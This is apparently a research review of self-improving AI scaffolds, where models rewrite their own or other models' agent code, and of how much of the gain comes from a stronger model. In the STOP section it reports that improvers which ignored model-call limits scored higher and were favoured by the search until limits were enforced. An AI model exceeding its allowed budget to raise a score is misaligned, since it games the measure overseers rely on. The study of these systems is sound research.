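Suppose a small model passes 40 of 100 tasks with the seed scaffold. It passes 52 after a search in which it writes its own edits, and 60 after a search in which a stronger model writes them. The stronger model's search gains 20 points, of which 12 are the same-model gain and 8 are the premium. Researchers who ran only that search would report the 20 points and wouldn't know that the small model could have gained 12 of them alone.

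The split measures how much the gain changes when one model is substituted for the other, but not where the gain comes from. The 12 points might come from the small model's logs or from advice it already knew. The other 8 might come from the stronger model's greater knowledge or from a more careful reading of the same logs.

The premium is also hard to distinguish from noise. With 100 tasks, each pass rate in the example has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between 52 and 60 has a standard error of up to about 7, so a premium of 8 could easily be luck.

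More tasks would help with that, but they wouldn't reduce the variation between searches. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian and colleagues repeated each search three times with the same models and tools. The standard deviation of the final scores averaged 3.6 points, and the widest range was 20 points. Scores varied most where the meta-agent had written fixed rules for answering, because one logical error could spoil the answers to a whole benchmark.

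The split is safer to report in points than as a percentage. In the example, 60% of the gain would be the small model's own, and a percentage like this works when the gains are large. But if the total gain were 2 points and the same-model gain 1, a one-point error in the same-model gain could move its share from 50% to either 0% or 100%. Luo and colleagues give a similar warning about the fraction of the gap between teacher and student that distillation closes. The same-model gain can also be negative, if a model's edits make things worse, and then the premium is larger than the whole gain.

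Unequal budgets can also create a premium. A stronger model may use more rounds or more computation per round, or write a scaffold that calls the target model more often. Lin and colleagues gave every pair of models the same budget for edits and the same limit on turns per task. But Qian and colleagues let the meta-agents decide when to stop, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tested its scaffolds 6.8 times on average, compared with 2.7 for Grok 0.1. Differences in reasoning effort can have a similar effect. Scaffolds that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for GPT-5.4-mini scored 71.1% at its lowest effort setting and 85.6% at its highest, so changing one model's setting can produce an apparent premium of 14.5 points.

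Which model is "stronger" depends on the task. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-235B was the best of seven meta-agents on software repairs, with an average gain of 8.2 points, and the worst on a tool-use benchmark, with 0.6. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE on FiNER with GPT-5.1 as a stronger Reflector for DeepSeek-V3.1. Without a playbook, GPT-5.1 scored less than three points higher than DeepSeek on that task, so a small extra gain from using it as the Reflector would be little evidence of what a much stronger model could add.

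How researchers measure $J$ also matters. Lin and colleagues feed in tasks in batches and score each batch before the meta-agent reads its logs, which keeps the answers from leaking into the scaffold. But the average score includes early batches, when the scaffold had hardly changed, so it probably understates both the final scaffold's gain and the differences between meta-agents.

### Three views of who deserves the credit

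Robeyns and colleagues object to the structure of the loop in Hu and colleagues' ADAS, where a fixed meta-agent improves a separate target agent. The archive contains only target agents, so the meta-agent's discoveries can't change how it searches. In SICA, the agent that solves the tasks also edits its own code, so an improvement can help it do both.

This definition is sensible for someone interested in compounding, but it is based on which program makes the edits, so it doesn't show whether a stronger model supplied the ideas. If GPT-3.5 had filled both roles in ADAS, the search would still not count as self-improving, even though the whole gain would have come from GPT-3.5. SICA does count, although some of its reasoning comes from a second model.

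On the distillation view, the scaffold carries a teacher's knowledge in text and code. Luo and colleagues cite a system in which a capable model writes software tools that a lighter model then uses, which lets the lighter model do things the capable model worked out. They don't assume that every search transfers knowledge this way. Before calling a search like ADAS distillation, they would want to see the student's program enforce a principle that came from the teacher, such as when to check a result.

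The main difficulty for this view is that a scaffold can also help the model that wrote it. Qian and colleagues tested models on questions about what people in short stories believe and want. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 76.1% without a scaffold and 87.2% with scaffolds it had written for itself. Its scaffolds also raised GPT-5.4-mini to 81.3%, above Gemini's unaided score. Both results are hard to explain if the scaffolds only passed on Gemini's ability to answer the questions.

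The evidence is narrower than the averages make it look. Across five meta-agents, most of Gemini's improvement came from one of the four benchmarks, and its scores fell slightly on two of the others. Defenders of the distillation view can also reply that Gemini was its own teacher, which Luo and colleagues' definition allows, but distillation in that sense doesn't imply that a stronger model was involved.

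A third view is that the gains come from the scoring loop, which can supply information that neither model had. ACE provides some of the best evidence for this. On FiNER, the same DeepSeek model gained 7.6 points when the Reflector could see the correct answers to the training questions, but only 0.4 when it couldn't, so nearly all of the gain depended on answers that people had provided. On AppWorld, removing the answers reduced the gain only from 17.0 points to 14.8, because a program that crashes or fails still gives useful feedback.

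Dependence on outside judgement is an old problem for self-improving programs. Ren and colleagues mention EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Its success relied heavily on a user who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

The meta-agent still has to turn feedback into edits, however, and some do this much better than others. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, every meta-agent had the same 195 practice questions with answers. On average, GPT-5.5's scaffolds rose from 64.1% on the first test to 92.4% on the best one, while Codex 5.3's rose from 57.3% to 69.3%. The number of tests a meta-agent ran had almost no correlation with the final score ($r = 0.17$). That doesn't prove that extra feedback is useless, because the meta-agents chose how often to test, and struggling ones may have tested more.

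## What happened when the Self-Taught Optimizer ran on weaker models?

Some models turn feedback into useful edits much better than others, and an early experiment suggested that some can hardly do it at all. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) had a language model rewrite the program that does the rewriting. Scores rose when GPT-4 did this and fell when GPT-3.5 did.

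In STOP, the same model writes the scaffold and does the work inside it. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 therefore changed the model in both roles, and GPT-3.5 never had GPT-4's help. This means the disappearance of the gains isn't evidence that they came from distillation.

### How the improver rewrites itself

The scaffold in STOP is a short Python program that the paper calls an improver. It takes a utility function $u$ that scores solutions, a starting solution $s$ and a language model $L$, and returns a new solution

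$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

that should score higher. The solutions are programs as well.

The researchers wrote the first version, the seed improver. It prompts the model with the starting solution and the utility function's source code, and instructs it to be creative and return a better solution. It collects one batch of answers, scores each one and returns the best.

Since an improver is itself a program, it can also be the solution that needs improving. This requires a way to score improvers. STOP uses the meta-utility, which is the average score of the solutions that an improver produces on a set of tasks $D$:

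$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L)).$$

In each round, the current improver works on its own code, with the meta-utility as the score to raise:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

The main experiments used a task called learning parity with noise. A program receives 100 strings of ten bits, each with a label showing whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the positions is odd or even. A few labels are wrong. The program must then label 20 new strings, and guessing would get about half of them right. Ten positions have only 1,024 possible subsets, so a program can check every one against the examples and keep the one that fits best. The improver must get the model to write a program that works and finishes within two seconds.

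One round then goes as follows:

1. The current improver puts its own code into the prompt, along with a description of the meta-utility.
2. The model writes a batch of new improvers. The settings printed in the paper allow six answers per batch.
3. Each new improver attempts the parity task five times. Every time, it prompts the same model to improve a simple starting program, and returns the best parity program it finds.
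4. The average accuracy of those programs is the new improver's score. The improver with the highest score takes over for the next round.

The same model is the meta-agent in step 2 and the target agent in step 3. In step 2 it sees placeholders instead of the parity task, so it can't write the answer into the scaffold. The seed's prompt contains no logs of earlier attempts. A gain in STOP therefore passes the substitution test automatically, but little of it comes from execution evidence.

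### What GPT-4 gained

Zelikman and colleagues ran the process five times with a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 and tested the improvers on 50 new instances of the parity problem. The mean score rose over the first three rounds. Five runs is few, but each round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

They then took one of the better improvers, the product of four rounds, and used it on five other tasks without further changes. GPT-4 still did all the work. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024), in a revised *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, give these scores:

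| Task | Starting program | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying random logical formulas (3-SAT) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network in two (maxcut) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The scaffold clearly wasn't specific to the parity task. But its code, which the paper prints in full, is much less sophisticated than one might expect from these scores. It sends three batches of prompts instead of the seed's one, at three different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are), and returns the best program from all of them. It never shows the model an improved program to build on. A line meant to adjust the temperatures has no effect because the loop has already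 fixed which ones it will use.

Much of the gain may therefore come from extra attempts. Suppose that each program GPT-4 writes for the 3-SAT task solves either all of the formulas or none. Tripling the number of programs would then raise the seed's 21.2% to

$$1-(1-0.212)^3 \approx 51\%,$$

which is more than half of the improvement. The rest could come from the mix of temperatures, a small change to the prompt's wording, or luck.

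Another improver, which GPT-4 produced after ten rounds, is also mostly repeated sampling, with varying temperatures and a rule for when to stop. It keeps a list of the three best programs and alternates between exploring new ideas and exploiting good ones. But the code writes the prompt only once, before the loop begins, so every batch starts from the original program and the list never affects the prompt.

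The baselines also suggest that extra model calls help. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a simple loop by hand that makes as many calls as allowed, picks the best result and repeats until the budget runs out. It scored 64.2% on the parity task, compared with 61% for the seed. Before the researchers strictly enforced the call limits, improvers that ignored them scored higher, so the search favoured those improvers.

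GPT-4's result still counts as real self-improvement of a scaffold. Without being told what to change, the model wrote working code that used the available budget better, even if the underlying idea was just to make more attempts.

### What went wrong with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral

The Self-Taught Optimizer ran 25 times with GPT-3.5 instead of five. Only three runs (12%) gained at least 3%, and the mean score fell. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%. Some of the three successes may also have been noise. With GPT-4, the hand-written loop's score has a margin of 0.9 points over ten runs. If that is a standard error, single runs of the same unchanged program varied by about three points.

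GPT-3.5 scored 65% with the seed improver, four points more than GPT-4, so a poor start doesn't explain the failure. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this lead mainly to GPT-4's more ambitious programs, which more often ran out of time. One of these programs tried to train a neural network for a thousand passes over the data. GPT-3.5 also had plenty of room to improve, since a good parity program can get nearly everything right.

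Its ideas were generally reasonable. Like GPT-4, it proposed genetic algorithms and local search, but its code was often too simple or simply wrong.

One kind of mistake is specific to programs that edit themselves. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote improvers that replaced random strings in the code, with a small probability for each line. If each line has a 2% chance of being broken, a ten-line parity program stays intact 82% of the time, but a fifty-line improver only 36% of the time. Such an improver can do well on the parity task and then break its own code in the next round. The meta-utility can't detect this in advance because it measures how well an improver handles short task programs, not other improvers.

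Other runs got stuck. If most of the new improvers were harmful, one that accidentally returned its input unchanged could score highest. On the parity task, it would get the starting program's score, which is still better than the score for crashing. In the next round, this improver receives its own code and returns that unchanged too, so the run makes no further progress.

The seed's selection rule made GPT-3.5's decline worse. It returns the best of the new candidates without comparing them with the current version, so if all six candidates in a batch are bad, the least bad one still replaces a decent improver. Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, analyse similar rules and note that a loop which accepts every proposal may fall below its starting point. They prove that if a new version must beat the old one by more than the measurement error, then with high probability the average score won't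 fall. Keeping the old improver as a fallback would probably have prevented much of GPT-3.5's decline. So the failure to improve is evidence about GPT-3.5, but the decline is partly a result of how the researchers wrote the seed.

Zelikman and colleagues added Mixtral, an open model, in the revised paper. Its mean score also fell, though more gradually. Mixtral mostly made small, harmless changes, such as rewording the prompt, improving the documentation or storing results for reuse. It was also poor at improving the parity programs themselves, while GPT-3.5 was not, at least with the seed improver.

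### A threshold, but for which job?

With this seed and budget, GPT-4 could improve its own scaffold, but GPT-3.5 and Mixtral mostly couldn't, and the same-model gain was negative on average for both. None of the runs could measure a stronger-model premium, so the experiment shows a capability threshold for self-editing but provides no evidence of distillation.

Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the gap between the models may partly reflect "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow. But a gradual difference in skill can produce the same pattern. If a round yields six candidates and each has a 30% chance of beating the current improver, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. That falls to 26% if each candidate's chance is 5%. When no candidate is better, the round can leave the improver worse unless there is a fallback.

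On these assumptions, a budget of 36 candidates would raise the weaker model's chance of finding an improvement to 84%. Zelikman and colleagues similarly say that a larger budget or a stronger scaffold might overcome some of the weaker models' limitations. The threshold also applies to models that are now long out of date. In Lin and colleagues' example, Qwen3.5-9B proposed the same fix as Opus, which suggests that small models could write at least some useful edits by 2026.

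The rerun also can't tell us which job GPT-3.5 failed at, because swapping the model changed the meta-agent and the target agent together. Two of the four possible pairings are missing:

| Model writing the improvers | Model the improvers call | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Rose over three rounds |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Fell |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | No run |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | No run |

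The third pairing matters most for distillation. Testing it would have taken few resources, since the finished improver is only about 50 lines long and needs no new search. Researchers could have run GPT-4's improver with GPT-3.5 on the parity task and compared the result with GPT-3.5's 65%. The paper's appendices report no such run. The transfer tests come closest, but they changed the task and kept GPT-4.

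The evidence suggests that editing was GPT-3.5's main weakness. It wrote parity programs at least as well as GPT-4 when both used the seed, and the failures Zelikman and colleagues describe were in its improvers. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-3.5 might also have been worse at using a good improver. Its parity programs also determined each candidate's score, so erratic programs could have led the search to pick the wrong candidate.

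GPT-4's improver would probably have helped GPT-3.5 somewhat, because most models do better when a program can choose among more of their answers. But even a large gain would be weak evidence that GPT-4 had passed on expertise, because GPT-3.5 could plausibly have thought of sending three batches of prompts instead of one. Its difficulty seems to have been turning ideas into working code.

### Did GPT-4 discover its search strategies?

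The best-known part of the paper is the list of strategies that GPT-4 proposed. In beam search, the improver keeps the few best programs so far and tries to improve each of them. In a genetic algorithm, it combines parts of good programs and makes random changes. In simulated annealing, it sometimes accepts a worse program to escape a dead end, but less and less often as the search goes on. The improvement process didn't select every one of these strategies.

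All three are standard methods that long predate language models, so GPT-4 almost certainly knew them from its training data. The claim of discovery is therefore about applying them to a language model's calls. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before human researchers published Tree of Thoughts, a scaffold that resembles the beam search, in 2023. Zelikman and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that GPT-4 proposed several scaffolding techniques "despite not having them in its training data".

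The revised version is more cautious and describes the techniques as older than the training cutoff. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 certainly didn't invent genetic algorithms or simulated annealing. They also note that they cannot access the details of the training data, and that other researchers had used simulated annealing on a language problem by 2020. They still consider it new to apply these methods automatically to a model's own scaffold. That seems fair, since human researchers also get credit for scaffolds that adapt old algorithms.

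The code suggests that GPT-4 recalled the general methods and adapted them with mixed success. Only a small share of its genetic algorithms used the language model to combine and alter programs. Many of the others changed random characters or joined pieces of two programs, which almost never produces working code.

The simulated annealing example has a subtler flaw. It uses a single temperature both to set the randomness of the model's answers and to decide whether to accept a worse program. A starting value of 1 is sensible for setting randomness, but with scores between 0 and 1, it also leads to accepting a program that is 0.1 worse about 90% of the time ($e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$). GPT-4 used a real analogy between the two kinds of temperature but didn't adjust the numbers to fit.

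Later work suggests that models depend heavily on recall for algorithms like these. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, trained three open models to stop recalling a particular algorithm, then gave them problems that called for it. Each model had 128 attempts at each of 20 algorithms. Without hints, all three models failed every attempt at 9 of the algorithms. Blocking words from an algorithm's name, with no retraining, also cut the recovery rate sharply.

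The result may not carry over to GPT-4, because the 20 algorithms didn't include beam search, genetic algorithms or simulated annealing, and the three models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues also found that models tended to recover algorithms with simple structures or core ideas. Beam search just keeps the best few candidates and continues from them, so a model might well reinvent it.

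Whether GPT-4 recalled these methods or reinvented them makes no difference to the question of distillation, because the knowledge was its own either way. It may matter for how long self-improvement can continue, because a model that draws mainly on methods it already knows would tend to use the most obvious ones first. Zelikman and colleagues observed that GPT-4's changes generally became smaller and less creative over successive rounds, even though the prompt still required novelty. Later rounds mostly kept the central idea of an earlier one and added refinements such as stored results or temperature schedules. There were exceptions, such as the ten-round improver, which got its explore-and-exploit scheme only in round seven.

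## Does the question go away when an agent edits its own code?

An agent that edits its own code can still have outside help, because that code can call several models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own repository. According to the main text, each agent analyses its own logs and proposes the next feature. But according to an appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does both of these jobs, and the agent then implements what o1 proposes.

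### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is deliberately simple. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for shell commands and one that can only view or overwrite whole files. The main benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub. One iteration goes like this:

1. The system draws a parent from an archive of working agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring.
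2. It gives o1 the parent's code and the details of a task that the parent failed. These include the GitHub issue, the log of the attempt, the parent's patch, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results.
3. o1 summarises what went wrong, lists possible improvements and picks one, which has to be useful in any repository. It writes this up as a GitHub issue, with suggestions for the implementation.
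4. The parent, running on Sonnet, receives the issue as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
5. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks and, if it shows basic competence, 50 more. The best candidates attempt 200 in total.
6. The agent enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

o1 does the diagnosis and decides what to build, while Sonnet edits the code and solves the tasks. The editing matters too, since Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same feature could lead to very different scores.

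The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) paper uses o1 for the separate step of analyzing the agent's performance because o1 had "better reasoning capabilities than other [foundation models] available". It doesn't treat this step as essential, and says there are "no fundamental limitations preventing the DGM from autonomously analyzing its own performance".

That may well be right, but besides reasoning better, o1 also saw the hidden tests, which the agent never sees while solving a task. A weaker model with those tests might write a better diagnosis than a stronger model without them. The researchers checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign that the tests' answers had leaked into the agents.

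### What the gains look like with other models inside

After 80 iterations, the score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On the Polyglot coding exercises, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The Polyglot search used three models, because o3-mini solved the tasks while Sonnet still did the editing.

The researchers then put other models into the first and best agents from each search:

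| Search | Model solving the tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

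On SWE-bench, all three models scored about 20% with the first agent, even though Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the successor to 3.5. This suggests that the first scaffold limited all three, perhaps because it could only overwrite whole files. The newer Sonnet also gained the most, which is hard to explain if the improved scaffold mainly supplied knowledge that weaker models lacked. The search may still have needed o1 to notice what was wrong.

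The Polyglot results fit distillation better. o3-mini started far behind Sonnet but almost caught up using a scaffold that Sonnet had written, while Sonnet gained only 1.3 points, or about three exercises. The scaffold may have included practices that Sonnet already followed and o3-mini didn't, or it may have fixed some trouble with the original tools that only o3-mini had. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but with 225 exercises, gains of just over one point are well within the margin of error.

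The best agents also make several attempts at a task and use another model to pick the best attempt. The main text doesn't name that model. If it was stronger than Sonnet, part of the final score came from its choices during the test itself.

### Ablations that leave o1 in place

No reported run removes o1 or replaces it with a weaker model. This is understandable on SWE-bench, where one run takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000. Polyglot is much cheaper. Running o3-mini on 60 tasks costs about $5, so testing all 80 agents would cost at most $400, plus the cost of the editing. The researchers ran the full system three times on Polyglot to check its stability, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

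They removed other parts of the system instead:

| Version | What changes | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Fixed meta-agent | The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Normally a parent $p$ edits its own code to produce a child, $c = p.\text{modify}(p)$. In the version with a fixed meta-agent, the first agent $g_0$ edits the parent instead, so $c = g_0.\text{modify}(p)$. The pseudocode shows no other change. *Hyperagents*, a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, also uses this version and describes it as keeping the fixed step that writes the instructions. Both versions had o1's issues, so comparing them tests the effect of recursion but can't show whether those issues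 were worth 19 points on SWE-bench or none.

The fixed meta-agent achieved 19 of the full system's 30 points of improvement on SWE-bench, and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Recursion seems to account for the remaining 10 or 11 points, but the full system also produced more agents that could still edit code, about 41 of 80 compared with 26 for the fixed meta-agent. A better editor should break fewer agents, so this could be a real benefit of recursion. But it also gave the full system more candidates to choose from, and its SWE-bench run cost more than twice as much.

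The version with no archive gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. o1 presumably still wrote its issues, so a strong model's help wasn't enough to make the search work. Without an archive, each agent builds on the last, so one bad edit can harm every agent after it.

### Group-Evolving Agents keeps the same helper

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) lets agents learn from each other's experience. Two parents pool their past edits, failed attempts and logs, and a reflection module reads all of it before proposing changes to each, whereas in the DGM o1 receives the history of only one parent. The reflection module runs on o1 throughout, including in the paper's rerun of the DGM, which serves as the baseline.

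Their system rose from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench, while the DGM rerun reached 56.7%. Both searches began with Claude Haiku 4.5 editing the code and solving the tasks, then switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. Some of the 51-point rise therefore probably came from a better model solving the tasks. The scaffold also contributed, because the best agent beat the first one with every model the researchers tried in both agents.

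Comparing the two systems avoids this problem, since both followed the same schedule of models and produced 60 agents. But the two scores don't seem to come from the same tasks. A score of 71.0% matches 355 successes out of 500 but no whole number out of 60, while 56.7% matches 34 out of 60 but no whole number out of 500. Unless the scores are averages over several runs, one system was tested on the full benchmark and the other on a small part of it.

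Even a clean comparison would show only the value of sharing experience, because both systems use o1. In the last third of the search, o1 may not have been the stronger model anyway. It dates from 2024, and it did the reflection for Sonnet 4.5, which dates from late 2025. A run in which Sonnet did its own reflection would have tested whether using o1 helped, but Weng and colleagues report no such run.

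### SICA does its own diagnosis

SICA, the coding agent from Robeyns and colleagues, looks through an archive of earlier agents and their results, then chooses and makes the next improvement without a separate model to decide what to build. Over 15 rounds, costing about $7,000, its score on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

SICA's instructions to its coding agent recommend an o3-mini helper for tricky algorithms or mathematics, but the paper doesn't report how often the agent consulted it while editing. For programming, o3-mini was not clearly stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did the rest of the work. In the DGM's first agent, o3-mini scored 3 points more than Sonnet on SWE-bench and 18 points less on Polyglot. SICA's gain is therefore probably close to a same-model gain, though not purely one.

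Some of that gain came from speed. SICA stopped every attempt after five minutes, and its first version could only change a file by rewriting it completely. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may have lowered the early scores and that much of the initial improvement came from faster, cheaper editing. The scores also fluctuated, falling from 44% to 27% in round 13 and then rising to 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to 7 points, and the best of 16 noisy scores tends to be too high.

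The SICA paper has no run with a fixed meta-agent, so the effect of recursion is unknown. The nearest substitute is the greedy version of the DGM, which imitates SICA's rule of always building on the best agent. It scored 39.7% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.0% for the DGM version with a fixed meta-agent and the usual archive. If recursion helped the greedy version, its narrower search seems to have cancelled out the benefit.

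### Hyperagents drops the diagnosis step

*Hyperagents* describes the fixed instruction step as a bottleneck and removes it. The meta-agent gets the code, the earlier results and the number of iterations left. Its starting instruction is essentially to modify any part of the codebase. It can also rewrite itself, including its prompts and memory, but the researchers' rules for scoring agents and choosing parents stay fixed.

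The table gives the models in each role and the median test scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Polyglot scores are for the full benchmark.

| Task | Model that edits | Model that solves | Start | Fixed meta-agent | Editable meta-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | 0.084 | not reported | 0.267 |
| Predicting whether a conference accepted a paper | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.710 |
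| Designing rewards to train a simulated robot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.372 |
| Grading solutions to olympiad maths problems | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | o4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 after 50 iterations | 0.610 after 200 iterations |

The Polyglot run is the closest thing to a DGM run without o1. It used the same models for editing and solving, and o1 isn't on the list of models. The score on the full benchmark rose by 18.3 points, compared with 16.5 in the original DGM. So a gain of this size doesn't require o1, as Zhang and colleagues had supposed.

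The DGM may still have benefited from o1, because the new system also had a different starting point. Its file tool could already display selected lines and replace a piece of text, features the DGM had to develop during its search. The new system's meta-agent could also rewrite itself and see the whole archive, and either ability might have made up for the loss of o1.

Switching off the meta-agent's self-improvement cut the median paper-review score from 0.710 to 0.0. The starting agent also scored zero, because its answers were in a format the scoring program couldn't read, so its score doesn't show that GPT-4o can't judge papers. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. In a typical run, the fixed meta-agent failed to solve this formatting problem in 100 iterations, even with Sonnet 4.5 behind it. This suggests that the starting meta-agent, with its one vague instruction,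 was very poor, and that almost any change to it might have helped.

Better instructions from people helped nearly as much. After the researchers rewrote the DGM's diagnosis prompt by hand for the new tasks, the DGM scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards, neither significantly different from the editable system's score.

The robot task is the best evidence of a same-model gain, since Sonnet 4.5 both edited the scaffold and worked inside it. The search used rewards for walking forward, while the held-out test required rewards that make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved by rewarding height directly. However, the same runs also optimised paper review, so GPT-4o's results influenced which agents the search kept.

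A further experiment tested recursion more directly. The researchers took agents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design and gave them a new job, improving a program that grades olympiad solutions. They froze the meta-agent so it couldn't improve further, and transferred the meta-agent and the task-solving part separately. After 50 iterations, the median gain was 0.62 with only the evolved meta-agent, 0.10 with only the evolved task-solving part, and zero with neither.

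Sonnet 4.5 wrote the evolved meta-agents itself, so it became better at improving other programs without a stronger model making the edits. The advantage may be temporary, however, because earlier experience seems to have helped the meta-agents improve sooner more than it raised the score they could eventually reach. When they could keep rewriting themselves for 200 iterations, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference.

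### One model in every role

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses no second model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash plays text-based games, rewrites the scaffold it plays in, and rewrites its procedure for improving that scaffold. Across five games, its average progress rose from 18.9% to 33.1% when the procedure stayed fixed, and to 41.4% when the model could edit the procedure too. As in the DGM, more than half of the gain came without recursion. On held-out levels of a sixth game, the two versions did about equally well. The recursive version scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.36 on three groups of levels, the last being the hardest, and the fixed version scored 1.00, 0.96 and 0.34.

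Even here, the editor is more capable than the player, because the model can reason at length while it edits but not while it plays. Zhou chose this so that longer reasoning during play couldn't explain the gains. But the scaffold might record conclusions that the model can reach only by reasoning at length, in which case some of the gain would be a kind of distillation within one model. The main results include no run with reasoning switched on during play, which would show how large that part could be.

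No stronger model can help this system when the player almost never succeeds. On NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, progress rose only from 0.0% to 0.2%. With almost no successes to learn from, the model had little evidence of which edits were useful.

### How the designs do on the three tests

| System | Origin: did the content come from the target agent's runs? | Substitution: could the target's own model have written the edits? | Recursion: did the agent get better at improving? |
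|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Partly, since o1 reads the logs but adds its own ideas | Unknown, since o1 always does the diagnosis | Probably, by 10 or 11 points over a fixed meta-agent |
| Group-Evolving Agents | Partly, with logs from two agents | Unknown, for the same reason | Not tested separately |
| SICA | Partly, since the agent studies earlier results | Largely yes, apart from any help from o3-mini | Not tested |
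| Hyperagents | Partly, since the meta-agent can read earlier results | Yes for robot rewards, unknown for the other tasks | Yes, though the advantage may not last |
| Hierarchical Self-Improvement | Partly, since feedback from the games guides the edits | Yes, if the model may reason longer while editing | Yes on the search tasks, but not clearly on held-out levels |

Measuring o1's contribution to the DGM would require rerunning it on Polyglot with Sonnet, instead of o1, writing the issues from the same logs and hidden tests. Repeated runs of the full system varied by only about 2.3 points on Polyglot, so three runs with each model could probably detect a difference of 5 points. This would show whether Sonnet needed o1's diagnosis, but not whether o3-mini needed Sonnet, because o3-mini would still be solving tasks with a scaffold written by another model.

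## How much more does a stronger meta-agent achieve for the same weak model?

*AI4AI at Test-Time* used the same weak model, GPT-5.4-mini, in every target agent and varied only the meta-agent, the model that wrote the target agent's scaffold. It tested eight meta-agents, including GPT-5.4-mini itself. On average, GPT-5.4-mini gained about half as much from its own scaffolds as from those of GPT-5.5, the best meta-agent, but this share ranged from nearly 100% on one benchmark to nearly zero on another.

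### How the experiment worked

The tasks test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. The team, from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, used text versions of four benchmarks:

- BigToM has 1,200 two-choice questions about someone who may or may not have noticed a change.
- Hi-ToM has 1,200 questions about nested beliefs, such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks the apple is, with up to four levels of nesting.
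- MMToM-QA has 600 questions about a person looking for things around a house. *Who Knows What* (2026) notes that these are two-choice questions as well.
- MuMA-ToM has 900 three-choice questions about two people who may be helping or hindering each other.

Each meta-agent worked inside a coding tool such as Cursor. It received instructions, a file showing how to call GPT-5.4-mini, and 195 practice questions with their answers, 5% of the total. It could write any kind of scaffold, from a better prompt to a program that works out the answer itself, then test it on the practice questions, study the mistakes and revise. The instructions described the task as a competition judged mainly on average score and secondarily on how few tests the meta-agent used. They forbade internet searches and hard-coded answers.

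After the meta-agent finished, a person ran its scaffold on the hidden test of 3,900 questions. The four benchmarks contain exactly 3,900 questions in total, so the test seems to include the practice questions. Leaving those out would change a typical result by only about a tenth of a point, because practice scores averaged just two points or so higher than final scores.

### Half the gain without a stronger model

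GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% with a plain prompt. It averaged 68.1% with scaffolds it had written for itself, which is more than the larger GPT-5.4 managed with a plain prompt (61.9%). With GPT-5.5's scaffolds it averaged 87.5%. Dividing the gain into same-model gain and stronger-model premium, as before, gives

$$\underbrace{0.387}_{\text{gain with GPT-5.5}} = \underbrace{0.193}_{\text{same-model gain}} + \underbrace{0.194}_{\text{premium}}.$$

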